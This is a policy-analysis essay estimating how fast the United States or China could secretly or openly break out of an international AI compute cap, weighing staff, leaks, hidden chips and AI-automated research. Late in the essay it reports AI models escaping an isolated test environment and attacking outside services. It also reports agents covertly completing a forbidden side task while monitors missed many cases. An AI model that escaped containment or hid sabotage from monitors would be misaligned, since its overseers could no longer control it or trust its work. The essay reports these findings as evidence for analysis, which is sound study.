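Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, is the strongest evidence that a large project can stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union founded it in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and presented it as a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, said it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But they did not understand its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

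If 30,000 people kept Biopreparat's secret for 15 years before one decisive leak, the leak rate was about one in 450,000 per person per year, less than half of Grimes's figure. But many employees probably believed the official story, and if only 5,000 understood what Biopreparat was for, the rate was one in 75,000. A single case can't establish either rate precisely. At the higher rate, 340 people working for 15 months would have about a 0.6% chance of exposure.

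The Soviet nuclear programme was larger still, with more than 600,000 people by 1951, including miners and builders, according to Holloway's figures. The United States knew that the programme existed but not how fast it was progressing. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely appear in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Both programmes had advantages that a secret AI project might lack. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet scientists had few chances to travel or speak privately with foreigners. Nobody offered them a large reward or a safe way out for their families. If Soviet institutes had been required to send their staff to a foreign office twice a year, Biopreparat would probably not have lasted 15 years.

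On the other hand, the Soviet bioweapons programme needed about a hundred times as many people as one training project. After Pasechnik defected, the Soviet government denied his account and allowed only limited visits to a few sites in 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A similar dispute over a training project could last longer than the training.

### Secrecy in the two countries

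| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | Ranked 57th of 180 countries by Reporters Without Borders in 2025; journalists often publish leaks from AI labs and government | Ranked 178th; journalists report job moves and pay, but can't safely expose a state project |
| Staff mobility | Staff can resign, change employer and travel, and many are foreign citizens | Some leading researchers and their relatives need permission to travel |
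| State secrecy | Clearance rules and criminal penalties, but also courts and committees of Congress that can ask questions | The party controls the courts, legislature and security services |
| Rival's intelligence reach | China has many possible contacts in American labs, and hackers whom American officials linked to China stole the records of 21.5 million people, mostly from clearance checks | China killed or imprisoned up to 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012, according to the New York Times |

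The United States has nevertheless kept some large secrets. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only after Hiroshima. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. But Soviet intelligence had informants inside the Manhattan Project. In a covert breakout, discovery by a rival's spies would matter more than discovery by the press, and China could learn of an American project even if the public did not.

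China's control over travel does more to keep a project hidden than its control of the press. A Chinese specialist who wanted to report a project would contact a foreign government, not a newspaper, but an offer of asylum for the specialist's family does little good if the family can't leave the country. An agreement that guaranteed safe travel for relatives and regular private meetings with inspectors would therefore raise the risk of exposure more in China than in the United States, where such contact is already easier. This would give Chinese officials strong reasons to resist those terms.

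As a rough guess, p might be about one in 500 for a secret American project and one in 5,000 for a Chinese one, if an agreement provided rewards and some protected contact. If 500 people knew and the work took 15 months, the chance of exposure would be about 71% for the American project and 12% for the Chinese one. If each rate could be three times higher or lower, the range is 34% to 98% for the American project and 4% to 31% for the Chinese one. Exposure would be less likely than this if a team's members were all similarly loyal. Inspectors could also discover either project by finding its hidden chips.

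The other side would have to learn of the project within its first nine months to have at least six months' warning. At the central rates, the American project has about a 53% chance of being discovered that early, and the Chinese project about 7%. A covert breakout would therefore be a serious risk for an American president, even if inspectors found none of the chips. Chinese leaders might reasonably expect their staff to keep the secret until the model was finished.

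## Can AI systems stand in for missing researchers?

A small secret team is easier to hide than a large one, and AI systems can already do much of the work that once required more engineers. They write code, run experiments and tune kernels with limited supervision. But no published evidence shows them directing a frontier training run on their own, or fixing one that has gone wrong. A breakout team could probably manage with fewer people than Llama 3 needed, provided some of them could judge what to train and when to stop.

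### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

- At AL0, AI plays no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
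- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement.

Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, where humans still give close direction. None of it reached AL5. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic produced them by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

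If the 26% of work took no human time and the rest took as much as before, a project that once needed 340 people would need about 250. The 26% can't be converted directly into staff, however, because supervision takes some time, which would raise the number, and AL3 work also saves time, which would lower it.

OpenAI said in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Such a system could run many of the small experiments needed to prepare for a breakout, but somebody would have to choose them and notice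 when one had gone wrong.

### Outside checks

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this division of labour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with what the companies say about their own systems.

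A report by IFP, a think tank in Washington, distinguishes software engineering from research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on engineering is much better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a test in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and try to confirm the findings. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Engineering may be most of what a project needs for a breakout just above a low cap, where published recipes exist.

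Two results suggest that taste is improving too. IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Another Anthropic study looked at 129 moments in research projects, and in 64% of them models proposed a better next step than the human researcher had taken. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic picked those moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher had chosen well.

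None of this shows whether AI speeds up a lab's work as a whole. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. Staff opinion is no more reliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey whose size and wording made it weak evidence. Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace by September.

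METR has since reached a different conclusion, estimating on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the gain came from AI itself. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR's team disagreed on some points.

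This is the best evidence so far because METR, unlike Epoch, could see unreleased models. But it is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

A breakout team should not infer from this result that it could halve its research time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, along with some of the world's most experienced researchers and a great many chips. A new team with a few hundred agents would get a smaller gain.

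### Tuning kernels for Huawei's chips

Kernel writing is among the easiest engineering work to automate. A program can check within minutes whether a new kernel gives the right numbers and how fast it runs, so an agent can try dozens of versions without asking anyone.

On an Anthropic test that asks models to make training code faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. By April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast. That code must have been running at less than 2% of its possible speed, so the test is weak evidence of how much models could speed up kernels that engineers have already tuned.

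The Shenzhen institute that gave DeepSeek's finished V4 model further training on Ascend chips has published a harder test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AscendGYM*, give agents working kernels from real training and inference jobs and ask for faster ones. One of them, which adds two sets of numbers and rescales the result, takes 8.77% of the calculation time when a small Qwen model processes a short text. The time an agent saves depends on that share:

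**share of time saved = kernel's share of the time × (1 − 1/speedup)**

Doubling the speed of this kernel would therefore save about 4.4% of the calculation.

The benchmark has 48 kernels, and the Shenzhen team has published results for the 17 easiest. Agents could test up to 80 versions of each. The score rewards speed and penalises gains that come late in a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes:

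**score = 100 × log₂(final speedup) − 50 × Σ (share of budget used × gain at that point)**

Each gain is measured in doublings. An agent that doubled a kernel's speed in one step after using half its budget would score 100 − 25 = 75, and one that did so at the end of its budget would score 50.

The results varied widely by model and coding program. GPT-5.6 made the kernels about 1.69 times as fast on average in OpenAI's Codex, but only 1.05 times as fast in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 did best, more than doubling the speed of seven kernels in Claude Code, compared with three for GPT-5.6 in Codex. But about 70% of the combinations of model and program averaged less than 1.2 times the original speed.

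If kernels that took a quarter of a training run became 1.69 times as fast, a 200-day run would finish about 20 days sooner. That is useful, but a team can lose months to porting problems. The easy kernels in these results also exclude sparse attention, which caused the most trouble in the V4 work. In his newsletter *Import AI 482*, Anthropic co-founder Clark expects the benchmark to help China make its own chips more efficient and so reduce the effect of export controls. That seems right for individual kernels, but each test ran on a single chip, so the benchmark doesn't measure communication between chips.

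In another *AscendGYM* experiment, a smaller OpenAI model scored higher at every budget when it started with five written lessons from earlier tuning, in most cases on other kernels. The measurement settings differed slightly with and without the lessons, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. If the advantage holds up, some of an experienced kernel engineer's tacit knowledge can be written down for an agent and used after the engineer leaves.

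### When a large run fails

An agent can test 80 versions of a kernel, but a team can't repeat a run on 100,000 chips 80 times to see which decision was right. Many faults also appear only at full scale, and an experiment at that scale interrupts the work of every chip.

Agents can still help by reading logs from thousands of machines faster than any engineer, comparing a failure with earlier ones and drafting a repair. ByteDance's ordinary software already removes suspect machines without waiting for a diagnosis. People would still have to decide what to do when the evidence is ambiguous, for instance when the error curve jumps and the cause could be the data, a new kernel or a chip that returns wrong numbers.

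No published test measures how well AI makes such decisions on a large cluster. METR concluded that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested a related skill by having agents measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that was sometimes physically wrong, without telling them so. Clark reports that only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings when the simulator lacked real physics. Anthropic's 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) failed. A chip with silent data corruption poses a similar problem, because the agent has to doubt a tool that reports no error.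 The best models may therefore soon become useful at diagnosis, although a cluster is far more complex than the single heated sample in this experiment.

### The gap between American and Chinese assistants

DeepSeek's September model matched Claude Opus 5 on one set of programming tasks, by DeepSeek's own measurements, but the gap in research work looks larger. FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks, gives agents money to spend on data and computation and scores the models they produce. Clark reports these results, in points gained:

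| | With $10 per task | With $200 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 25.5 | 29.6 |

Kimi was the best open-weight model in the test. With 20 times the money, Opus 5.5 gained another 13.4 points and Kimi only 4.1. On this evidence, a Chinese team using Kimi would get less from each agent than one using Opus 5.5, and giving its agents more chips for experiments would not make up the difference. But the tasks are tiny compared with frontier training, and a Chinese lab may have a better model that it has not released.

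Chinese engineers can currently narrow the gap by using American models. The Shenzhen team got its best results on Huawei's chips from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in third place. GLM-5.3 produced at least one correct kernel on ten of the 17 tasks when it worked through Codex, though it did better through Claude Code. In an open breakout, American companies would presumably cut off access to their models, leaving China to tune its chips with weaker ones when it most needed help.

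American labs also have more chips to run assistants on. But a model is easier to move than a person. If Chinese spies copied the parameters of the best American model, China could run as many copies as its chips allowed, whereas a researcher who returns to China can work for only one team. IFP wants government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model parameters from theft. Those guidelines may do more to limit China's research capacity than restrictions on where researchers travel.

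### Old models under a new cap

The MIRI draft lets companies run existing models, which would be as good after eight years as on the first day, while human specialists would retire or lose practice. A government could also save records of earlier runs for its AI agents to consult. The gap between the two countries' AI assistants would remain unless one side stole or secretly trained a better model.

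The later a cap arrives, the better the AI assistants a breakout team would have. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast suggests AI could do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. If the companies are right and a cap arrives in 2029, a country might need only a handful of specialists to break out. Under Plan A, both countries would keep improving their assistants, so the number of human researchers would matter less each year.

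Scher thinks AI will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. He points out that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. His proposals include checking what users ask models to do, restricting declared chips to approved models and preventing the spread of models that can do AI research. These measures could work in licensed data centres, but they could not recall an open-weight model that a government had already downloaded, or stop it from running on hidden chips.

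A secret project's chip supply would limit how many agents it could run. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100-equivalent can serve ten agents. An agent workforce like Anthropic's would then occupy 3,000 chips. In the first section's example, with 20,000 chips, setting aside 3,000 throughout would lengthen the training run by about 26 days. A project with 2,000 hidden chips could not run that many agents even if it did no training. But 300 agents working day and night would need only 30 chips.

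A project could further reduce the compute that agents take from the large run by running many of them during the preparatory research, when the small experiments leave most of the cluster free, and shutting most of them down once the large run begins. Kernel tuning also takes little compute. Opus 5 used about 82 million tokens per kernel in Claude Code, which would take one chip about 11 hours if it handled 2,000 tokens a second.

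Fewer staff would also mean fewer possible informants. In the previous section's example, 500 people knew about the project. If 340 of them were technical staff and AI reduced that group to 150, the total would fall to 310. The chance of exposure over 15 months would then fall from 71% to about 54% for the American project and from 12% to about 7% for the Chinese one.

However, AI agents could expose a secret project if they escaped its cluster. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A project could cut its cluster off from the internet, but its agents would then be less useful for finding public code and papers.

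Someone would also have to check the agents' work. Researchers at Scale AI told agents to build a successor model while covertly pursuing a forbidden side task. Clark reports that the agents completed the side task in 48% of 374 runs. Automated monitors, set to limit false alarms to 2%, caught only 56% to 81% of those successes. The agents were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they would sabotage a project unprompted. But a small team that left most of its coding to agents could not assume that it would notice a serious flaw.

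### Which experts become more valuable

Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans still set the direction, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's index is still far below that level. A more cautious guess is that a breakout project the size of Llama 3 could now manage with 100 to 200 technical staff instead of 340, if it had strong models and enough chips to run them.

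AI systems would save the most labor in routine programming, data cleaning, kernel tuning and small experiments. A shortage of people for those jobs would delay a breakout less than it would have in 2024. The remaining staff would spend more of their time checking and directing the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already found that human code review slows its work now that Claude writes so much code.

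A leader who can tell a promising experiment from a useless one would direct hundreds of agents in addition to a human team, so both good and bad decisions would have larger effects. The same is true of the few infrastructure engineers who have diagnosed rare faults on very large clusters. If a secret American project lost half of its ordinary programmers to the clearance rules, AI could do much of their work, but it could not yet replace half of the people capable of leading the run.

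That advantage may not last, since models are also getting better at choosing experiments. But if labs still need human judgement for some years, automation could make people who have it scarcer. Junior engineers learn to judge large runs partly by writing the code and fixing the small failures that agents now handle. Labs that stop hiring juniors for that work will have fewer people ready to lead a run ten years later.

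## Would people or chips run out first in each country?

AI agents let a small team do more work, but the agents and the team's experiments both need chips. If the forbidden model were moderately above a strict cap, either country would probably have enough chips for an open breakout, and research would take up most of the time. In a covert breakout, both countries would probably run short of chips before they ran short of people.

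### How people and chips combine

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine to produce an output. A common one is:

**Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and K is the computing capacity available for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to chips. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution:

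**σ = 1/(1 − ρ)**

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more chips per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the pace of research.

Suppose a lab has L = 1 and K = 1, chips count slightly more than people (a = 0.4), and the preparatory research for a forbidden model takes four months. If the lab loses nine-tenths of its staff, its pace becomes:

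σ = 0.5: Y = 1 ÷ (0.4/0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.22

σ = 2: Y = (0.4 × √0.1 + 0.6)² ≈ 0.53

The table gives the research time for this case and three others.

| | Pace at σ = 0.5 | Research time | Pace at σ = 2 | Research time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff and chips | 100% | 4 months | 100% | 4 months |
| A tenth of the staff | 22% | 18 months | 53% | 8 months |
| A tenth of the chips | 16% | 26 months | 35% | 12 months |
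| A tenth of the chips, ten times the staff | 17% | 24 months | 212% | 2 months |

The last row is the most relevant to a country with many researchers and few chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, hiring ten times as many people saves less than two months out of 26. At an elasticity of 2, it makes the lab twice as fast as it was with all its chips. That is hard to believe, since each researcher would have a hundredth of the chips they were used to. An elasticity of 2 might hold for small changes, but probably not for one this large.

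The weight a also depends on the starting mix of people and chips. If a lab has a large cluster and only one researcher, and both inputs are set to 1, then under the formula with a = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, adding any number of researchers would increase its pace by at most two-thirds, which is absurd. A forecaster therefore has to know whether labs are already short of people or of chips before using the formula.

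### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress explosively with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, the chip supply caps the pace of progress no matter how many AI researchers a lab runs.

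The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the study compared this change with the growth in computation per employee. Its first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes people and chips strong substitutes.

In their second version, they counted how many experiments a lab could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Computation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The result was σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra people are useless without extra experiments.

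Neither number is reliable. The first falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of chip prices. The second depends heavily on the assumption that the ratio of research to training computation was the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from one report of how OpenAI divided its computation in 2024. The assumption holds constant the number of possible large experiments, which is one of the two inputs they were studying, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

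The disagreement shows that a better study would have to determine whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large training runs. If they do, a clever team can make a lot of progress with a few chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives evidence that many useful ideas come from small experiments. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations and estimated the computation behind each from the paper that introduced it. He found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, the figure cited earlier. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

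Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training records across a cluster, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A hidden team with very few chips could more easily invent a better way to adjust a model's parameters than a better way to run a large cluster.

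Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so his figures leave out failed attempts and many later tests at full scale. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued to 2028, the median such innovation would need 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's limit for a training run.

Testing whether an idea works at scale takes more compute than coming up with it. Scher cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) on innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the run, such as a change in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. The paper compares a modern transformer at several sizes with one without the improvements made since 2017, and with an older design called an LSTM. A team restricted to small experiments could reject an idea that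 would have helped in a large run, or adopt one that wouldn't.

Economists still make very different assumptions about whether labour or computation limits AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out labour and makes algorithmic progress depend only on computation for experiments, partly because that simplifies the mathematics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of human labour and of computation for experiments, running AI researchers, and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of chips for experiments could hold back progress but leaves the problem to future research.

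The elasticity σ probably depends on how close the forbidden model is to models that developers have publicly described. Just above a low cap, a team could follow published methods and check them in small experiments, so σ might be above 1. Beyond the published frontier, many questions would require large experiments, and σ could be well below 1.

### Whether talent or chips hold China back

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones for three reasons: world-class talent, ways around export controls, and the distillation of American models. But it argues that skilled people, data and better algorithms are irrelevant without enough computing power, and that better algorithms multiply the value of chips but can't replace them. In terms of the production function, this assumes a low elasticity of substitution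 between researchers and chips.

Anthropic competes with these labs and supports tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said much the same. He said that money had never been a problem for his company, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025).

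Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will make only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, relays IFP's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1% to 2% of the American total, which includes other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. IFP puts American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. Counting each B300 as two H100s, which is slightly too low, American production is about 14 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's is 125,000 to 320,000.

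DeepSeek-V3 is the usual counter-example. The largest Llama 3 model took about eleven times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, on better chips, and performed about the same or worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes this as a sign that models could keep improving even if the supply of computation stopped growing. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are roughly right, good researchers cut the computation needed for a model of that quality (W in the formula for breakout time) by a similar factor.

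Anthropic and the Hudson Institute both write about a race, in which the country with more chips can always train a larger model. In a breakout, a government needs enough chips for one particular model, and its rival's larger supply doesn't make that model harder to train. An estimate reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* implies that China has around two million H100-equivalents. It puts the number smuggled into the country through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total.

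A tenth of that total could train the model in the earlier example, which needs 5 × 10^26 operations, in about three and a half months at 27.5% utilisation. So China could have far less computing power than the United States and still have plenty for an open breakout from a strict cap.

In a breakout, talent would be the most dependable of the three advantages Anthropic lists. American companies could cut off access to the models that Chinese labs distil, and new smuggling would become harder, though China would keep the chips it already had.

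### How many chips a secret project could hide

The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips China could secretly divert under Plan A if it began a year before the agreement. If both sides work competently, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the chips later.

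In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the open projects together have 200 times as many chips for that work as the secret project. The AI Futures team briefly explained the secret project's slow progress by citing this gap and the question of how many algorithms would leak, not a shortage of staff.

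A rough calculation suggests they were right to treat chips as the tighter limit. A team the size of the Llama 3 project, about 340 people, would be 5% of the roughly 7,000 technical staff at American and Chinese AI companies. The secret project would have only 0.5% of the chips. With the same weight as before (a = 0.4), its research would proceed at 0.8% of the open projects' combined pace if σ is 0.5, and at 1.7% if σ is 2.

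The two elasticities lead to opposite advice on what the project should try to get more of:

| | Gain in pace at σ = 0.5 | Gain in pace at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many chips | 88% | 28% |
| Twice as many staff | 3% | 64% |

Each extra person would also be another possible informant. The comparison uses today's staff numbers with chip numbers for 2029, and it treats the open projects as one team. Those projects would duplicate much of each other's work, so the secret project would not be quite so far behind any one of them.

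The project's range of 0.1% to 1.4% would be about 14,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents if applied to American production in 2026 alone. A covert project in the next year or two would therefore have tens of thousands of chips, or perhaps a few hundred thousand, but not millions. Smuggled chips would be an obvious source for China because their export records are false or missing. But many of them are probably in large data centres, where inspectors could find them without records.

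### Four breakouts from a strict cap

The formula for breakout time, T = max(C, P) + R + W/(U × F), can now account for both people and chips. Suppose that a cap as strict as MIRI's has been in force for two years, and that frontier staff have moved to other work but kept most of their skills. The US or Chinese government then decides to train a model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations.

The ranges below are guesses based on the estimates in earlier sections, so the results are an illustration and not a forecast.

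| | Open, United States | Open, China | Covert, United States | Covert, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips (C) | 0–1 month | 0–1 month | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| Gathering people (P) | 1–3 months | 1–3 months | 4–12 months | 2–6 months |
| Research (R) | 2–6 months | 3–12 months | 4–10 months | 4–10 months |
| Utilisation (U) | 30–40% | 20–35% | 25–40% | 25–40% |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000–1 million | 100,000–300,000 | 20,000–200,000 | 20,000–200,000 |

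China's open breakout has the widest range of research times because moving the training software to Huawei's chips could add up to nine months. The covert projects would probably use Nvidia chips, in China's case mostly smuggled ones, so neither would have to move its software. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many chips the United States could hide, so both covert projects are assumed to have the same number. The American one would take longer to gather its people because they need security clearances.

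The next table uses the middle of each range, except that the covert projects have 60,000 chips, roughly three times the lowest figure and a third of the highest. The final column shows the result with all the fastest values, then with all the slowest.

| | Gathering | Research | Training run | Total | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, United States | 2 months | 4 months | 0.7 months | 7 months | 3.5–10 months |
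| Open, China | 2 months | 7.5 months | 3.5 months | 13 months | 6–25 months |
| Covert, United States | 9 months | 7 months | 10 months | 26 months | 12–60 months |
| Covert, China | 9 months | 7 months | 10 months | 26 months | 12–60 months |

In the open American breakout, research takes more than half the time and the training run only about three weeks. No developer has published a run on 750,000 chips, so the assumed 35% utilisation may be too optimistic, but even at 10% the run would last two and a half months. A shortage of ordinary staff would not cause much delay. Losing a third of the researchers would lengthen research from four months to about 4.7 at σ = 2 or 4.8 at σ = 0.5. But the production function treats all staff as equal, so it does not capture the effect of losing most of the people who can direct a large run.

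Research is also the longest stage of China's open breakout, mainly because of the software for Huawei's chips. If China could assemble 200,000 Nvidia chips in well-connected clusters and do the research in four months, the breakout would take between nine and ten months instead of 13. At the slow end of the ranges, with 100,000 chips at 20% utilisation, the training run alone takes nine and a half months, so chips and the engineers who keep their utilisation high would matter almost as much as research.

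Chips are the main constraint in both covert breakouts. Gathering them takes nine months and the training run takes ten, so a lack of chips accounts for about 19 of the 26 months. Recruiting everyone in half the time would save nothing in the middle case. Twice as many chips would shorten the run by about five months if they took no longer to gather. The most useful staff would be those who can raise chip utilisation, since an increase from 32.5% to 40% would save nearly two months.

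The identical totals for the two covert projects depend on when each government starts hiding chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement takes effect. If either government hid chips that early as a precaution, they would already be in place when it decided to break out. Gathering people would then be the limiting step, and the middle totals would be about 25 months for the United States and 21 for China. A government that had already hidden its chips would therefore gain more from having its people ready too.

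The answer also depends on the size of the forbidden model. A government that gave an existing model more reinforcement learning might need only a tenth of the computation, or 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cut the covert training run from ten months to one. If the chips were also already hidden, the American project would take about 16 months and the Chinese one about 12, nearly all of it spent on recruitment and research.

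The covert research times may be too short, because they are based on the assumption that the team can learn what it needs from published methods and small experiments. If the number of chips available for experiments fell in proportion to the size of the cluster, a covert project would have 8% as many as the open American one. Research that takes the open project four months would then take the covert one about 12 months at σ = 2 and 32 months at σ = 0.5, and the whole breakout would take 31 or 50 months instead of 26. The uncertainty about the elasticity therefore changes the estimate by more than a year and a half, far more than the difference between the two countries' recruitment times.

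### When the cap is close to the frontier

Under Plan A, the cap rises with the frontier, so a forbidden model could need far more computation than the run in the four cases. Epoch AI has studied whether the largest training runs could reach 3 × 10^29 operations, 600 times the size of that run, by the end of the decade. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, a unified American national project could make a run of 3 × 10^29 operations possible by the end of 2027.

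A secret project could not do anything similar by brute force. With 500,000 H100-equivalents at 32.5% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10^29 operations would take about 58 years. If W stayed the same, the project could not finish even if it recruited every frontier researcher in its country.

The project's best hope would be better algorithms. If the computation needed for the same capability fell by a factor of three each year, the project could wait four years and then train the model in about nine months. If it fell by a factor of only one and a half each year, waiting and training would take at least ten years in total. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate comes from a different calculation but depends on the same two quantities.

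Plan A lets computing capacity grow but holds back progress in algorithms, partly because a secret project can use any algorithm that becomes public but can't benefit from chips in its rival's inspected data centres. Because Plan A makes research transparent, a new architecture could reach the secret project almost at once and reduce its need for inventive researchers of its own.

Other kinds of progress spread less easily. The AI Futures team's examples are large collections of reinforcement-learning tasks, models designed around particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale. A secret project would need its own specialists for these, and would have too few chips to test the large-scale methods properly.
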